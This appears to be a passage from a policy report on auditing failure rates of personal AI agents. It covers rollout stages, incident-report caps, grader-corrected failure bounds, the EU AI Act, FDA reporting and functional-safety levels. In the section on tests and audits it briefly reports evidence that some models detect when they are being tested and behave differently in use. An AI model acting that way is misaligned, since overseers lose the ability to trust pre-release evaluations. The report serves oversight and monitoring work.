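The developer should choose the phones at random rather than rely on employees and enthusiasts, who may use the agent differently from other users and are more likely to spot its mistakes. Random choice also makes the phones on the old release a fair comparison, since the January rise in calendar edits affects both groups. If the developer changes a prompt partway through a stage, the count starts again.

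Withdrawing a release and reinstalling the old version can't recall a message the new version sent or repair a memory file it corrupted, so the software should save a copy of the file before each update. Some faults, such as corrupted memory files, build up too slowly to show up in the early stages, so audits have to continue after the full release.

### Why a limit on reported incidents backfires

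A developer can meet a limit on reports without preventing any failures. A regulator or corporate customer might still choose such a limit because reports are easy to count. Suppose the limit is 300 confirmed reports per million runs and the example agent has 500. Its developer could reach 300 by preventing 40% of failures or, with almost no effort, by moving the report button two menus deeper so that users report 3% of failures instead of 5%.

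The limit also penalizes developers who make an honest effort to find failures. A developer who asks users after each run whether it went well might raise the reporting probability to 12.5%, which would raise the count to 1,250 with no change in the agent. A competitor whose agent fails three times as often, but whose users report 1% of failures, would have 300 reports and pass.

A better rule is to limit the audited failure rate and require developers to correct it for the failures that their detectors miss. Suppose two developers have agents that fail on 0.5% of runs, and each audits 10,000 runs with an automatic grader whose flags people then confirm. The first grader caught 60 of 100 known failures in a calibration test, and the second caught 30. Each developer divides the upper end of the interval for confirmed failures by the lower end of the interval for sensitivity:

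| | Better grader | Weaker grader |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed failures in 10,000 runs | 30 | 15 |
| Upper end for confirmed failures | 0.43% | 0.25% |
| Lower end for sensitivity | 50% | 22% |
| Corrected upper bound on θ | 0.85% | 1.13% |

The developer with the weaker grader finds half as many failures but gets a higher upper bound on the failure rate, which exceeds the 1% limit. The correction therefore gives developers a reason to look harder for failures. It works only if the known failures used to measure the grader's sensitivity are a random sample of the agent's real failures. Otherwise, a developer could inflate the measured sensitivity by using easy examples.

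The rule should also set a minimum audit sample. A 1% limit needs about 300 runs even if none fail, and 3,000 is more realistic. Developers should publish how they chose the runs, each run's probability of selection, how many users declined, who graded the runs, what counted as a failure, and the agent's total number of runs. A developer could still audit only a quiet week or instruct graders to be lenient. An outsider can make this harder by choosing the week after it has ended, supplying the random numbers that select the runs, and regrading some of them.

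### What the rules require in December 2026

Of the main official texts, only functional-safety standards set general numerical limits on failures. The EU's AI Act requires a monitoring plan and reports of serious incidents. US medical-device rules require reports and sometimes a study, while the US guidance on AI monitoring sets no requirements.

That guidance is NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 by the US standards agency. It draws on three workshops and 87 papers to list obstacles to good monitoring. Participants said they had no standards to monitor against and often didn't know what to measure. One called the recording of uncertainty in monitoring results "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored." Another complained that incident monitoring depends on news coverage. How often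 to monitor is still an open question, according to NIST's summary of the findings, *New Report*. The guidance does not give developers an official sample size or confidence level.

The AI Act puts duties on the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that puts it on the market under its own name. Article 72, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, requires the provider to collect and analyze performance data throughout the system's lifetime, following a written plan, but does not set an acceptable failure rate. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives shorter deadlines of ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 does not require the provider to report how many runs took place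 without an incident.

Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It's unclear whether sending one private message to the wrong person qualifies. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies applying the threshold uniformly as a key difficulty. The reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so Article 73 on its own would give companies an incentive not to look for incidents. Article 72 partly offsets this by requiring companies to collect data actively.

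In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement does not mention Articles 72 and 73, so they apply from the general starting date of August 2, 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so the two articles probably bind no one before December 2027.

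The same regulation dropped a planned binding template for monitoring plans. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. Technical standards are also late. As of October 2026, only one harmonized standard for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the parliament's researchers update.

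The example agent probably falls outside these requirements. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes exam scoring, sorting job applications and credit scoring among high-risk uses, but not managing ordinary calendars and messages. However, the agent's marketing could change its classification. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) explains that, under non-binding draft guidelines from May 2026, classification depends partly on a system's advertising, contracts and instructions. Agents that feed data to a decision-making system count as part of that system. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* adds that a general-purpose system can count as high-risk if its provider doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A company that sold the example agent to employers for ranking applicants would therefore have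 to plan for Articles 72 and 73.

US medical-device rules go further in one respect. Under the Food and Drug Administration's reporting regulation, 21 CFR Part 803, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, usually within 30 days. The same deadline usually applies to malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again, which manufacturers must report even if nobody was hurt. The agency warns that these reports can't establish how often a problem occurs. For some higher-risk devices, it can order a follow-up study of a defined group of patients, which can measure a rate. It can also approve planned changes to an AI device in advance if the manufacturer specifies the tests and the results that each change must achieve. An agent developer could likewise specify tests and required results for its updates in advance.

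Functional-safety standards cover equipment that has to work in an emergency, such as a valve that shuts off gas. IEC 61508, the general standard, defines four safety integrity levels. For equipment that has to act no more than once a year, they are:

| Level | Average chance of a dangerous failure when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
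| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The calculation depends mainly on dangerous failures that the equipment's own diagnostics miss. If these occur once in a million hours and engineers test the valve every year, the proof-test formula gives an average chance of failure of about 0.4%, which is within level 2. Better diagnostics lower the figure, but the manufacturer has to justify the share of failures they detect, just as sensitivity has to be measured.

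These limits would not transfer directly to a language model because they apply to random hardware failures. For software, the standard mostly prescribes development methods instead of a failure rate. A developer could still apply the idea to a safeguard around the agent. To reduce disclosures tenfold, the safeguard must fail at most one time in ten. That is the highest failure rate allowed at level 1, the least demanding of the four levels, and a confirmation screen may not meet it.

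### Tests, audits and privacy

People who agree on the statistics can still disagree about what evidence to require before approval. The argument for relying on pre-release tests is that they harm no one, whereas a field audit exposes real users to the failures it counts. Tests also have known right answers, apply equally to every developer and don't require access to users' messages.

Pre-release tests measure the wrong population of tasks. Rao and colleagues call these tests valuable but inherently limited, because they can't reproduce the variety of real use. They also cite evidence that some models can detect when they are being tested, so these models may behave differently in use.

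Supporters of field audits can answer that only an audit measures how often the agent fails for its actual users. A test set written in spring can't include the contact lists, memory files and seasonal habits that cause failures the next winter. Conditional approval also gives the developer a reason to keep looking for failures after launch. Failures do harm users during the audit, but without an audit the same failures would still happen and nobody would count them.

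The strongest argument for putting privacy first is that the audit itself intrudes on privacy. The example agent discloses private information about 100 times a week, while an audit of 3,000 runs lets graders read up to 3,000 people's requests in the same week, along with messages from others who never agreed to it. Many people choose an on-device agent so that no company can read these things. Removing names may not be enough to protect them. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help identify a user from an incident report. People who take this view would rather restrict what the agent can do than audit its runs.

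Private totals and on-device grading narrow this disagreement but don't end it, because the graders that fit on a phone are the least reliable. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent do more when there is stronger evidence that it is reliable. Pre-release tests are enough for drafting messages and suggesting appointments, since the user takes the final step. Sending and deleting without approval should require a field audit. A developer who won't collect field data can still offer the agent with a confirmation step, but shouldn't advertise a failure rate.

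### Who is responsible for an open-weight agent

Suppose a company with two employees builds an assistant on Muse Glimmer, gives it a name and puts it in an app store. Under the AI Act's definition, the company is the provider of that system, whether or not it charges for the app. If the app has a high-risk use, the monitoring duties will fall on those two people, although they did not train the model and can't retrain it from scratch.

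An audit of an app with 1,000 users needs the same 3,000 labeled runs as an audit of one with 100,000. Labeling them at two minutes each takes 100 hours, which is six minutes per user for the smaller app and a few seconds per user for the larger one. In 2026, European Union lawmakers let all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality-management system, previously available only to the very smallest, but this doesn't reduce the number of runs an audit needs.

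Meta, by contrast, has the staff to run audits but can't see the runs. Rao and colleagues cite a finding that developers don't know how people use their foundation models unless deployers monitor that use and report it to them. Meta also doesn't choose the app's prompts, tools or permissions, any of which can cause a failure.

Each party can be responsible for what it controls. Meta can publish test tasks, known kinds of failure and a grader with its measured error rates, which would save each small company from building its own. The app's maker has to check that grader on its own runs, decide which actions need approval, and be able to withdraw a release. Several small companies could share the cost of trained graders, but each would still have to estimate its own failure rate, because each app is a different release with different users.

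The AI Act supports part of this division. Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that supplies a general-purpose model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access it will give. This applies even if the model's weights are open, and the 2026 amendment lets authorities fine breaches. But a written agreement is difficult to arrange when anyone can download the weights without contacting Meta.

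Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidance on incidents, a company that uses the app in its work must take over the provider's reporting duties if it can't reach the provider, for instance because it gets no answer within 24 hours. This could easily happen if the provider has only two people and both are on holiday.

Nobody has these duties when a person downloads the weights and runs an agent privately. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, and there may be no app maker. The software that runs the model offers the most practical protection. It could ask for approval before irreversible actions by default and keep a local log that the owner can check, though the owner can switch both off.
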